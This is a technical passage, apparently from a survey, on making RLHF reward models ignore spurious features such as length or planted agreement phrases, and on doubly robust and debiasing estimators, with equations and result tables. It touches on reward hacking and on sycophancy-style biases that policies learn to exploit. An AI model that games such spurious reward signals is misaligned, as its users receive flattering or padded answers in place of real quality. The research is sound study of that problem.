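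A model used to check rewrites may approve ones that change the meaning, especially when other wording changes too. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether AI judges detect a small change in meaning, such as "often" becoming "always", when it appears alone and when it is part of a broader rewrite. The broader rewrite raised the false approval rate by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. One judge identified the change from "often" to "always" in its explanation but labeled it minor and approved the text. A checklist helped greatly, with three of the four judges then approving at most one altered passage each, though the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

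Crome's checker receives a detailed list of what affects the attribute being revised, but only a general instruction that everything else should stay the same. Giving it the lists for the other four attributes would be an easy improvement, since Gemini has already written them. People can also check a sample of the rewrites. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tests how well models change requested attributes of a text. It uses an AI judge to decide whether each rewrite is still grounded in the original, and a person who sees both texts and the judge's reasons can overrule the judge.

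## Reward models built to ignore spurious features

Good rewrites are hard to produce and check. Another approach keeps the answers unchanged and changes how the reward model learns. For example, a developer who suspects a length bias can add a term to the training loss that discourages scores from varying with length. This requires defining exactly what it means to ignore a feature, and finding a way to enforce that without counterfactual answers.

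### Counterfactual invariance

The usual definition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let $T$ be a text, here a prompt with its answer, and $Z$ a feature that should not matter, such as length. Write $T(z)$ for the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything not caused by $Z$ had stayed the same. A score $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

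$$f(T(z))=f(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

apart from cases with zero probability. Padding or trimming an answer would then never change its score. Such a score can depend only on the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect, written $T_Z^\perp$.

Nobody observes both $T(z)$ and $T(z')$, so ordinary data can't confirm invariance. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a statistical pattern that every invariant score must show. The pattern depends on the causal graph. Let $L$ be the label and $U$ a hidden common cause of $L$ and $Z$:

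$$T_Z^\perp\rightarrow L\leftarrow U\rightarrow Z\qquad\qquad T_Z^\perp\leftarrow L\leftarrow U\rightarrow Z$$

In the left graph the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. Both arrows point into $L$, so $T_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are independent, and an invariant score satisfies $f(T)\perp Z$. In the right graph the label causes the text, as when a critic settles on a star rating and writes a review to match. The label now links $T_Z^\perp$ to $Z$, so they are independent only among texts with the same label, and an invariant score satisfies $f(T)\perp Z\mid L$. This second condition can also apply when the text causes the label but data collection favoured certain combinations of $L$ and $Z$.

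Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. Veitch and colleagues marked the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the marks correlated with the star rating, as in the right-hand graph. They then measured the share of predictions that flipped when the marks changed. Training with a penalty for violating $f(T)\perp Z\mid L$ reduced that share to 1.4%, while the best result with the other condition was 2.8%. Strong versions of the other penalty also greatly reduced accuracy. On natural reviews with the same causal direction, this mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to the spurious feature.

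### Equal scores across bins

Preference data usually fit the left graph, since raters read the answers before choosing. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, from researchers at Meta and the University of Chicago, adds a direct arrow from the spurious feature to the label $L$ to account for raters who are swayed by that feature. This arrow also points into $L$, so the condition is still $f(T)\perp Z$. The approach can therefore discount even features that influence raters, if the developer judges that they should not count.

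To apply the penalty, the researchers sort answers into bins by the spurious feature, such as 10 to 30 ranges of length, and compare the reward model's scores in each pair of bins. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between two distributions' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. For score distributions $P$ and $Q$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(b)]\big)^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

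Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ from $Q$. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two scores are and also defines the family of functions $h$. With the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. If every long answer scores 1 and every short one scores 0, the squared MMD is 0.79. If long answers score $-1$ or $1$ equally often and short ones always score 0, both averages are 0, but the squared MMD is still 0.35 because the spreads differ.

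The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual preference loss, $P_m$ the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The unconditional version puts all answers into the bins together. The conditional version compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, which corresponds to $f(T)\perp Z\mid L$. The paper also gives a form for DPO, in which the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ replaces the score.

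### Four tests of the penalty

The researchers trained Llama-3 8B models with PPO on each kind of reward. Their sycophancy test used questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

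The causal graph explains why the conditional version did better. The researchers added the phrase more often to winning answers than to losing ones, so the label caused the text. An ideal reward that gives winners 1 and losers 0 therefore averages 0.8 among answers with the phrase and 0.2 among those without it, and the unconditional version penalizes this difference. Among winners alone the reward is always 1, so the conditional penalty is zero. The test shows that the penalty can suppress a planted phrase, but it is weaker evidence about sycophancy itself. The user's suggestion in these prompts is always correct, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty can stop a model from endorsing a false belief.

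To test length bias, the researchers used causal reward models to train 60 policies on AlpacaFarm data, varying the number of bins, the penalty weight and the KL coefficient. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward with various length penalties. At a given response length, the policies trained with causal reward models generally had higher win rates against the starting model. Reward models with heavier MMD penalties also ranked shorter answers higher, but a reward that overcorrected for length would have the same effect.

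The test of concept bias used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. The researchers filtered each training set so that positive reviews always involved one concept, such as food, and the policy had to classify a review as positive or negative. The bias measure records how far the presence of the concept shifts predictions, with zero meaning no shift. These are averages over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias, with accuracy on reviews that contain the concept:

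| | Bias, ordinary | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67% | 65% | 82% |

Both penalties reduced bias in every case, but the conditional model's low bias on IMDB is unimpressive because its accuracy was only 58%, and random guessing would produce no bias. The ordinary model's accuracy is also surprisingly low for such a simple task, so some of the gains on Yelp may come from more stable reinforcement learning rather than from removing the concept.

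In the discrimination experiment, the researchers selected 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mention demographic groups and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. They then asked the trained models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much each attribute affected the decision. When names only hinted at race and gender, the average effect was 0.224 with the ordinary reward, 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. The unconditional penalty reduced the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.036 and that of gender from 0.181 to 0.070, but that of race only from 0.230 to 0.213. The conditional penalty increased the effect of gender to 0.264. Neither penalty much changed general quality, as judged by GPT-4o.

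### Independence without invariance, and the reverse

The penalty enforces independence, which is weaker than invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing $Z$ would change a prediction. Their simplest example carries over to reward models. Suppose half the long answers and half the short ones have bullet points, and a reward model gives 1 to long answers with bullets and short answers without them, and 0 to the rest. Half the answers in each length bin then score 1, so the MMD is zero. Yet changing an answer's length while keeping its bullets would change its score every time.

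Invariance doesn't always imply independence either. The derivation from the left graph assumes that nothing connects $T_Z^\perp$ with $Z$ except through the label. If thorough answers take more words, thoroughness causes length, and the assumption fails. Let thoroughness $t$ and length $\ell$ be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.6. Then compare two rewards:

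$$r_1=t,\qquad r_2=t-0.6\,\ell$$

Padding leaves $r_1$ unchanged, so it is the reward a developer would want. But it correlates with length, so it is penalized. The second reward is independent of length and incurs no penalty, although padding an answer by one standard deviation lowers the answer's score by 0.6. The penalty therefore replaces an invariant reward with one that is biased against long answers. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure discards more information than necessary when a common cause links $Z$ to the rest of the text.

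Hard questions probably create such links. They tend to need long answers, so the longest bins contain mostly answers to hard questions. If those answers score well, the penalty lowers their scores. Part of this reduction is harmless, because the reward model can subtract the same amount from every answer to a hard question without changing how it ranks them. But if the longer answers to a particular hard question are also better, equalizing scores across bins makes the reward model rank those answers less accurately.

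One remedy follows from a more general condition in Fawkes and Evans's paper. An invariant score is independent of $Z$ among texts with the same values for a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between $Z$ and the score. A developer could therefore compare long and short answers only within groups of equally hard questions. This would control for difficulty but not for thoroughness, which varies between answers to the same question and is much harder to measure.

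Full invariance may not be desirable, since length can add to quality. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant score can be worse than another predictor even when the spurious correlation changes after training, because the invariant score ignores useful information that the feature affects. Fawkes and Evans add that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the feature $Z$ does not affect. If length affects everything in an answer, the only invariant reward is therefore a constant.

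### Splitting the representation

The MMD penalty also requires the developer to name and measure the spurious feature in advance. CausalRM is meant to avoid this. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from a graph in which a prompt and answer give rise to two sets of hidden factors:

$$z^{c}\leftarrow(x,y)\rightarrow z^{nc},\qquad z^{c}\rightarrow r,\qquad z^{nc}\dashrightarrow r$$

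The causal factors $z^c$ should determine the reward $r$. The non-causal factors $z^{nc}$, such as length and style, should not, and CausalRM is designed to remove the dashed arrow. The language model first turns the text into a vector $e$, called an embedding. An encoder then maps $e$ to 128 numbers for $z^c$ and 512 for $z^{nc}$, with some random noise. Three small networks use these numbers:

- The reward head computes the score from $z^c$ alone.
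- The decoder reconstructs $e$ from both sets of factors, so that the encoder can't simply throw information away.
- The adversarial head tries to predict the winning answer from $z^{nc}$.

Between $z^{nc}$ and the adversarial head is a gradient reversal layer. It passes the numbers through unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. The same training step therefore improves the adversarial head's predictions and changes the encoder to make $z^{nc}$ less useful for them. The complete objective is

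$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\omega}\;\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_1\mathcal{K}_c+\lambda_2\mathcal{K}_{nc}+\lambda_3\|e-\hat e\|^2-\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

where $\omega$ stands for the parameters of the adversarial head and $\theta$ for all the others. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial head's preference loss and $\hat e$ the reconstructed embedding. The terms $\mathcal{K}_c$ and $\mathcal{K}_{nc}$ are KL divergences between each set of factors and a standard normal distribution, and they limit how much information the factors can carry. In the adversarial model for users' objectives described earlier, by contrast, the adversary worked on the representation that produced the reward.

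Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and dialogue. Besides an ordinary reward model, they compared CausalRM with GoalRM, which learns representations that help to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and InfoRM, which has a single set of factors with limited information. The first four columns show how often each reward model preferred the right answer, on familiar and new kinds of data. The last two show the accuracy of the mathematics policies trained on it:

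| | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, new | Policy, familiar | Policy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The gains are consistent but small, with CausalRM's policy beating GoalRM's by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. InfoRM's policy did so badly largely because it stopped giving final answers in the required format. In new kinds of dialogue, an AI judge preferred CausalRM's policy in 31.6% of comparisons with GoalRM's, preferred GoalRM's in 17.8%, and called the rest ties.

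CausalRM also compares well with the MMD penalty, even when the penalty targets the right feature. Yang and colleagues grouped winning mathematics solutions by length and found that the standard deviation of the average score across groups was 0.09 with the MMD penalty and 0.03 with CausalRM. In the dialogue training data, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. On familiar test data where the phrase was uninformative, accuracy was 59.2% for the ordinary model, 66.8% for InfoRM, 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 70.6% for CausalRM.

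It is unclear why CausalRM's objective would produce these results. The adversarial term removes from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts the label. If length predicts the label, this term removes length too, while the preference loss encourages the encoder to put it in $z^c$. The formula does not distinguish a feature that causes the label from one that merely accompanies it. The planted phrase is an extreme case. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, then in training pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer won 94% of the time.

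Only the limit on information in $z^c$ directly discourages the model from keeping such a feature. The experiments partly support this explanation, since InfoRM has such a limit but no adversarial head, and it achieved two thirds of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary model in the test with the phrase. Without either limit on information, CausalRM's accuracy in that test fell to 46.0%. But removing the adversarial head also did harm and raised the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13, so the head evidently helps, though perhaps not by separating causes from correlates.

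### Tying the reward to the prompt

A third design gives the reward model a positive signal to follow, namely how well an answer fits its prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, call their method CARP and base it on this graph:

$$X\rightarrow W\rightarrow Y\leftarrow Z,\qquad W\rightarrow R$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $W$ the intention behind it, $Y$ the answer, $R$ the reward, and $Z$ everything else that shapes the answer, such as wordiness or flattery. CARP measures how much of the intention is present in an answer by trying to reconstruct the prompt from it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text by a small number of active features, turns the answer into a vector $u$. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's embedding $x$. The squared error is the answer's semantic alignment score, and a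 low score means a good fit:

$$s(u,x)=\|\hat A u+\hat b-x\|^2$$

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts, each with four answers from different sources. The answers share the prompt's intention but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use the intention and ignore the style. Lu and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability, given enough data, if intention and style are independent and contribute additively to the answer's embedding. Requests for brief replies and hard questions that need long answers violate the independence assumption.

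The reward model then trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\log\sigma\big((r_w-r_l)+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big)$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser. If the winner fits the prompt better, $s_w-s_l$ is negative, and the reward model must give the winner a larger lead to achieve the same loss. If the loser fits better, a smaller lead is enough. Lu and colleagues show that the resulting reward is

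$$r_{\text{CARP}}=r_{\text{ordinary}}-k\,s$$

This formula also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the ordinary reward still depends on length even if $s$ does not. Padding therefore changes the CARP reward by exactly as much as before. The method only makes style less important relative to fit, although Lu and colleagues say it removes style as a confounder.

One of their tests is consistent with dilution. They lengthened helpful answers and then shortened them again, trying to keep the content the same. The ordinary reward model's choices between the two versions split about 75 to 25, while CARP's split 52 to 48. Adding a large term unrelated to length would produce CARP's nearly even split by making the choice close to random. When the alternative was a long rewrite that drifted off topic, CARP chose the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary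 model.

On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM, the method that borrows answers from other questions. For the 2-billion-parameter model, CARP raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. These figures are for the best value of $k$, so they overstate CARP's accuracy if the researchers chose that value on RewardBench. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, CARP's picks had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model's.

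Fitting the prompt is only one part of quality. The decoder scored the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it scored the winner above the loser in only 48.7% of preference pairs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds information the labels lack. It also undermines their argument for a causal effect, which depends on winners usually fitting the prompt better. A wrong answer can be on topic, and a good refusal of a harmful request may look like a poor fit. They therefore ignore the score when the loser's is higher by more than a set amount, which affects about 7% of training pairs. Safety accuracy still fell slightly in both models.

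### When is a learned factor causal?

Calling one part of a representation causal doesn't make it so. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, point out that hidden factors are generally not identifiable without further assumptions, meaning that different sets of factors fit the same data equally well. Suppose correctness $c$ and confidence $s$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then

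$$\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent standard normal variables and contain the same information. A model that learned these mixtures would reconstruct every text just as well as one that learned correctness and confidence. Labels narrow the choice, but only to whatever predicts them best. In the earlier two-feature example, that was a mixture with weights of 0.81 on correctness and 0.31 on confidence.

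Ng and colleagues prove that two kinds of extra information can solve the problem. One is a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, such as length. If the distribution of the spurious factors changes enough with the stand-in's value, a model can recover the remaining factors, up to a reversible transformation. But the theorem defines those factors as independent of the stand-in, so the model would lose thoroughness along with length, as it does with the MMD penalty.

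The other is a diverse group of raters. If all raters respond to every causal factor but no spurious factor affects all raters, the causal factors are the ones that affect everyone. The proof also requires each rater's reward to be a linear function of the factors, with enough variation in the weights. The method can't distinguish a bias that all raters have, such as a liking for long answers, from a causal factor. It would also discard a real quality that some raters overlook, such as a correct drug dose that only doctors notice.

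Their experiments cover only the case with a known stand-in. They used small reward models built on BERT, an older language model, and varied how strongly the spurious feature predicted the right answer at test time. These are the lowest accuracies across the test conditions:

| | Planted agreement phrase | Concept in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
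| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |

The MMD penalty helped much less here than in its developers' tests. Even the method with a guarantee did not fully separate the factors. A reward model trained only on the supposedly spurious ones still reached 53% on the shoe reviews, compared with 60% for one trained on the causal ones.

CausalRM also has an identifiability theorem, but the theorem's assumptions don't match the training procedure. The theorem requires data from several environments in which the spurious factors behave differently, and a learned representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. CausalRM's training uses no environment labels, and its loss has no term that enforces the same distribution across environments.

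Interventions provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in mathematics solutions and recorded whether the score moved in the right direction. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 65.0%. When a wrong answer became correct, their scores rose in 86.6% and 63.7% of cases, respectively. Both edits make the final answer disagree with the working above it. A model that only penalized inconsistency would lower its score both times, so CausalRM evidently responds to correctness itself.

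That shows that $z^c$ contains a causal feature, but not that it excludes spurious ones. For length, Yang and colleagues compared average scores across different solutions. This tests independence, so it would not detect the reward model that combines length with bullet points. A direct test of invariance would edit the length of each solution while keeping its reasoning and final answer, and compare two rewrites as RATE does.

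## Correcting for how the training data were collected

A reward model learns from whichever answers developers collected. Usually one model wrote those answers, but the developers want to know how people would rate answers from a different model, the policy being trained. Statisticians face the same problem when they use records of patients whose treatments were assigned in one way to estimate how patients would do if treatments were assigned differently. Researchers now use several of the statisticians' methods in work on language models.

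In the simplest case, each reader gives one text a numerical rating. Let $g(y)$ be the average rating that text $y$ would get from all readers. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $g$ over the texts it generates, $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[g(y)]$. But the log contains texts from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, each with one reader's rating $R$.

The direct method fits a model $\hat g$ to the logged ratings, has the policy write new texts and averages their predicted ratings. RLHF works in much the same way, with the reward model as $\hat g$. The estimate is wrong if $\hat g$ predicts ratings poorly for the kind of text the policy writes.

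Importance weighting needs no model of the ratings. It averages the logged ratings themselves, after multiplying each by $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write a text, that text's rating counts double. This gives the right average because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w(y)R]=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,g(y)=V(\pi)$$

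The method requires correct probabilities for the logged texts. It also requires overlap, meaning that the reference policy had some chance of writing every text the policy might write.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two:

$$V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat g(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(R-\hat g(y))\big]$$

The estimate is correct in the limit if either $\hat g$ or the weights are correct. If $\hat g$ is correct, its errors on the logged ratings average out to zero, so the second term vanishes whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the second term equals the average of $g-\hat g$ over the policy's texts, which cancels the first term's error.

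### Causal Preference Optimization

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) turns these estimators into training objectives. Causal Preference Optimization (CPO) adjusts the language model to maximise the importance-weighted estimate, and DR-CPO maximises the doubly robust one. (Contrastive preference optimization, a variant of DPO, is also abbreviated CPO but is unrelated.) CPO and DR-CPO both use a numerical outcome for each text instead of preference pairs, so a developer can mark a hateful comment as bad without writing a better alternative.

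The data come from experiments that assign texts to readers at random. On social media, by contrast, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, which confounds the ratings. DR-CPO can still train $\hat g$ on such ratings, because it uses the randomised data to correct the errors in $\hat g$.

Lin and colleagues argue that their estimator is always unbiased on randomised data because the experimenter knows the probability of each text. The argument requires overlap, which fails if readers get texts at random from a fixed collection of $n$. Each text in the collection then has probability $1/n$ and every other text has probability zero, while a language model gives every possible text some probability. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the collection. This makes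 the weights usable, but they are no longer known exactly.

One dataset contained Reddit and Gab comments that annotators had marked as hateful or not. In the other, readers of short texts about the Hong Kong protests rated from 0 to 100 how far the US should support Hong Kong. The experimenters had built each of those texts from two or three randomly chosen themes, such as bravery or mistreatment, so the content was randomised as well as the readers. Lin and colleagues compared their methods with fine-tuning on the texts alone and with a version of RLHF that uses only the outcome model $\hat g$. The doubly robust estimates of the resulting models' rewards, where higher is better, were:

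| | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.219 | 24.5 |
| Outcome model only | 0.244 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 0.230 | 26.0 |
| DR-CPO | 0.245 | 25.2 |

On hate speech, DR-CPO barely differs from the outcome model in this table, though GPT-4 preferred DR-CPO's texts significantly more often. On the Hong Kong data, the outcome model was poor and left the language model worse than fine-tuning alone did. Plain CPO did best there, probably because $\hat g$ added more noise than it removed. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that doubly robust estimators don't always reduce variance and that plain weighting sometimes beats them.

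A further test reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating used to train the outcome model. As the theory predicts, this significantly harmed the method that relied on that model alone, but not DR-CPO. DR-CPO improved, which the theory doesn't predict and Lin and colleagues don't explain. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, and the task was highly subjective. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22.

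### A doubly robust estimator for pairs

Most alignment data consist of comparisons, not ratings. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended the method to them. Their target is the policy's total preference, the probability that a rater prefers its answer to one from the reference policy. Leaving out the prompt,

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g(y,y')\big]$$

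where $g(y,y')$ is now the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. This target makes sense even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The reference policy wrote both answers in each logged pair, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. The label $L$ is 1 if the rater preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Importance weighting can use each pair twice, once with $Y_1$ standing in for the policy's answer and once with $Y_2$:

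$$p_{\mathrm{IS}}(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(Y_1)\,L+w(Y_2)\,(1-L)\big]$$

The direct method has the policy write new answers $y$, and a preference model $\hat g$ compares them with the logged ones. Adding the weighted error of $\hat g$ on the logged pairs gives the doubly robust estimator:

$$p_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(y,Y_1)+\hat g(y,Y_2)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w(Y_1)-w(Y_2))\,(L-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2))\big]$$

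Suppose there are only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, and raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 70% of the time. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, while the policy gives $a$ 80% of the time and $b$ 20%. Two copies of the same answer tie, so each wins with probability 0.5. The true total preference is

$$0.8\,(0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.7)+0.2\,(0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.5)=0.56$$

A preference model stuck at 0.5 gives a direct estimate of 0.50. The correct weights are $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for $a$ and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for $b$. Half the logged pairs contain both answers, and in these $a$ wins 0.2 more often than the model predicts. The correction is therefore $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times(1.6-0.4)\times0.2=0.06$, which restores 0.56. Now suppose the developer wrongly believes that the policy itself wrote the logged answers, so that all weights equal 1. The correction is then zero:

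| | Correct weights | All weights equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct preference model | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Preference model stuck at 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

In practice, both the preference model and the estimate of the reference policy will be somewhat wrong. If the preference model estimates a 60% chance that $a$ beats $b$, and the developer thinks the reference policy produces $a$ 60% of the time, the direct method gives 0.53, importance weighting gives 0.50 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.551. The doubly robust estimator has a smaller error because its error depends on the product of the two mistakes.

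Xu and colleagues' method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximises $p_{\mathrm{DR}}$ minus the usual KL penalty. At each step the policy generates a few new answers, and training makes those that the preference model favours more likely. Training also raises the probability of the winner in a logged pair in proportion to how much the preference model underestimated its chance of winning.

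### Error bounds compared with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far each method's policy falls short of the best one when Bradley–Terry holds. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the typical error of the reward model and $\varepsilon_w$ the typical relative error in the reference policy's probabilities. With $n$ pairs and a policy class of complexity $v$, leaving out constant factors and a smaller term in $v/n$, the bounds are

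$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DRPO:}\quad & \beta+\sqrt{v/n}+\varepsilon_w\,\varepsilon_r\\
\text{PPO:}\quad & \beta+\sqrt{v/n}+\varepsilon_r\\
\text{DPO:}\quad & e^{-c/\beta}+\tfrac1\beta\sqrt{v/n}+\varepsilon_w
\end{aligned}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. With errors of 0.3 in the reward and 0.2 in the reference policy, the last term is 0.06 for DRPO, 0.3 for PPO and 0.2 for DPO. More data shrink the square-root terms, but these errors remain unless the auxiliary models improve too.

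A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. DRPO's advantage in the bounds is also smaller in some common situations. A developer who still has the model that generated the answers knows $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ exactly, so $\varepsilon_w$ is zero for DPO as well. If the answers came from an unknown mixture of models, $\varepsilon_w$ could exceed 1, and DRPO's bound would then be worse than PPO's. All the DRPO results assume that the weights never exceed a fixed limit.

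### What the experiments found

To test the estimator itself, Xu and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters so that they knew the true preferences. A policy trained with DPO had a total preference of 0.681 over its reference policy. They then estimated this number with correct and deliberately wrong ingredients. The wrong preference model returned random numbers, and the wrong reference policy was the base model before fine-tuning. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the square roots of the mean squared errors they report are:

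| Logged pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Both wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Having one correct ingredient clearly helps, but these errors are still large, given that always answering 0.5 would produce an error of only 0.18. With the wrong preference model, the error also stops falling at about 0.13, although in theory it should go to zero. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in this condition, which made the supposedly correct weights slightly inaccurate.

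The next test used a model with about a billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The available reference policy was trained on a filtered part of the data, so it didn't match the source of the logged answers. An AI judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of PPO, DPO and seven DPO variants, with win rates from 57.5% against the closest variant to 98.5% against the weakest. The judge was instructed to favour the shorter summary if both were clear, so these figures partly measure brevity.

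On the HH-RLHF dialogues, DRPO's results depended on the preference model. With a Bradley–Terry model, it beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly matched DPO. With a more general model that allows circular preferences, it outperformed every other method on prompts like those in its training data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a broader set of instructions, DRPO did only about as well as three DPO variants designed for noisy labels, but beat the other methods. Xu and colleagues expect DRPO to improve further with a preference model that allows for noise, but they did not test one.

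### Correcting AI labels with human ones

The same idea can correct for the bias of a cheap AI judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many AI labels with a smaller set of human ones. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 2,000 other pairs, the judge picks it 72% of the time and people pick it 58%. The judge's measured bias is 14 points, so we estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 56% of the large set.

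Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) applies this subtraction to the training loss. Write $\ell(L)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with human label $L$, and $\ell(\hat L)$ for the loss with the AI label. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DB}}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell(\hat L)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w\,\big[\ell(\hat L)-\ell(L)\big]$$

The AI judge also labels the human-labeled pairs, so the difference in brackets measures its bias. The weight $w$ adjusts for the possibility that different models wrote the answers in the two sets.

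The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, and when they disagree it equals $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ for the person's choice minus $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ for the other answer, because $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)=u$. Each disagreement pushes the policy towards the person's choice with constant strength. In ordinary DPO the push fades once $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ is much higher for the winner than for the loser, but here it doesn't, so training needs another way to limit this difference. The paper's guarantees assume that rewards are bounded.

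A second method, DIPO, corrects an AI judge's estimate of the total preference in the same way. Its bound, like DRPO's, contains a product of errors, so exact weights would compensate for a judge that stays biased.

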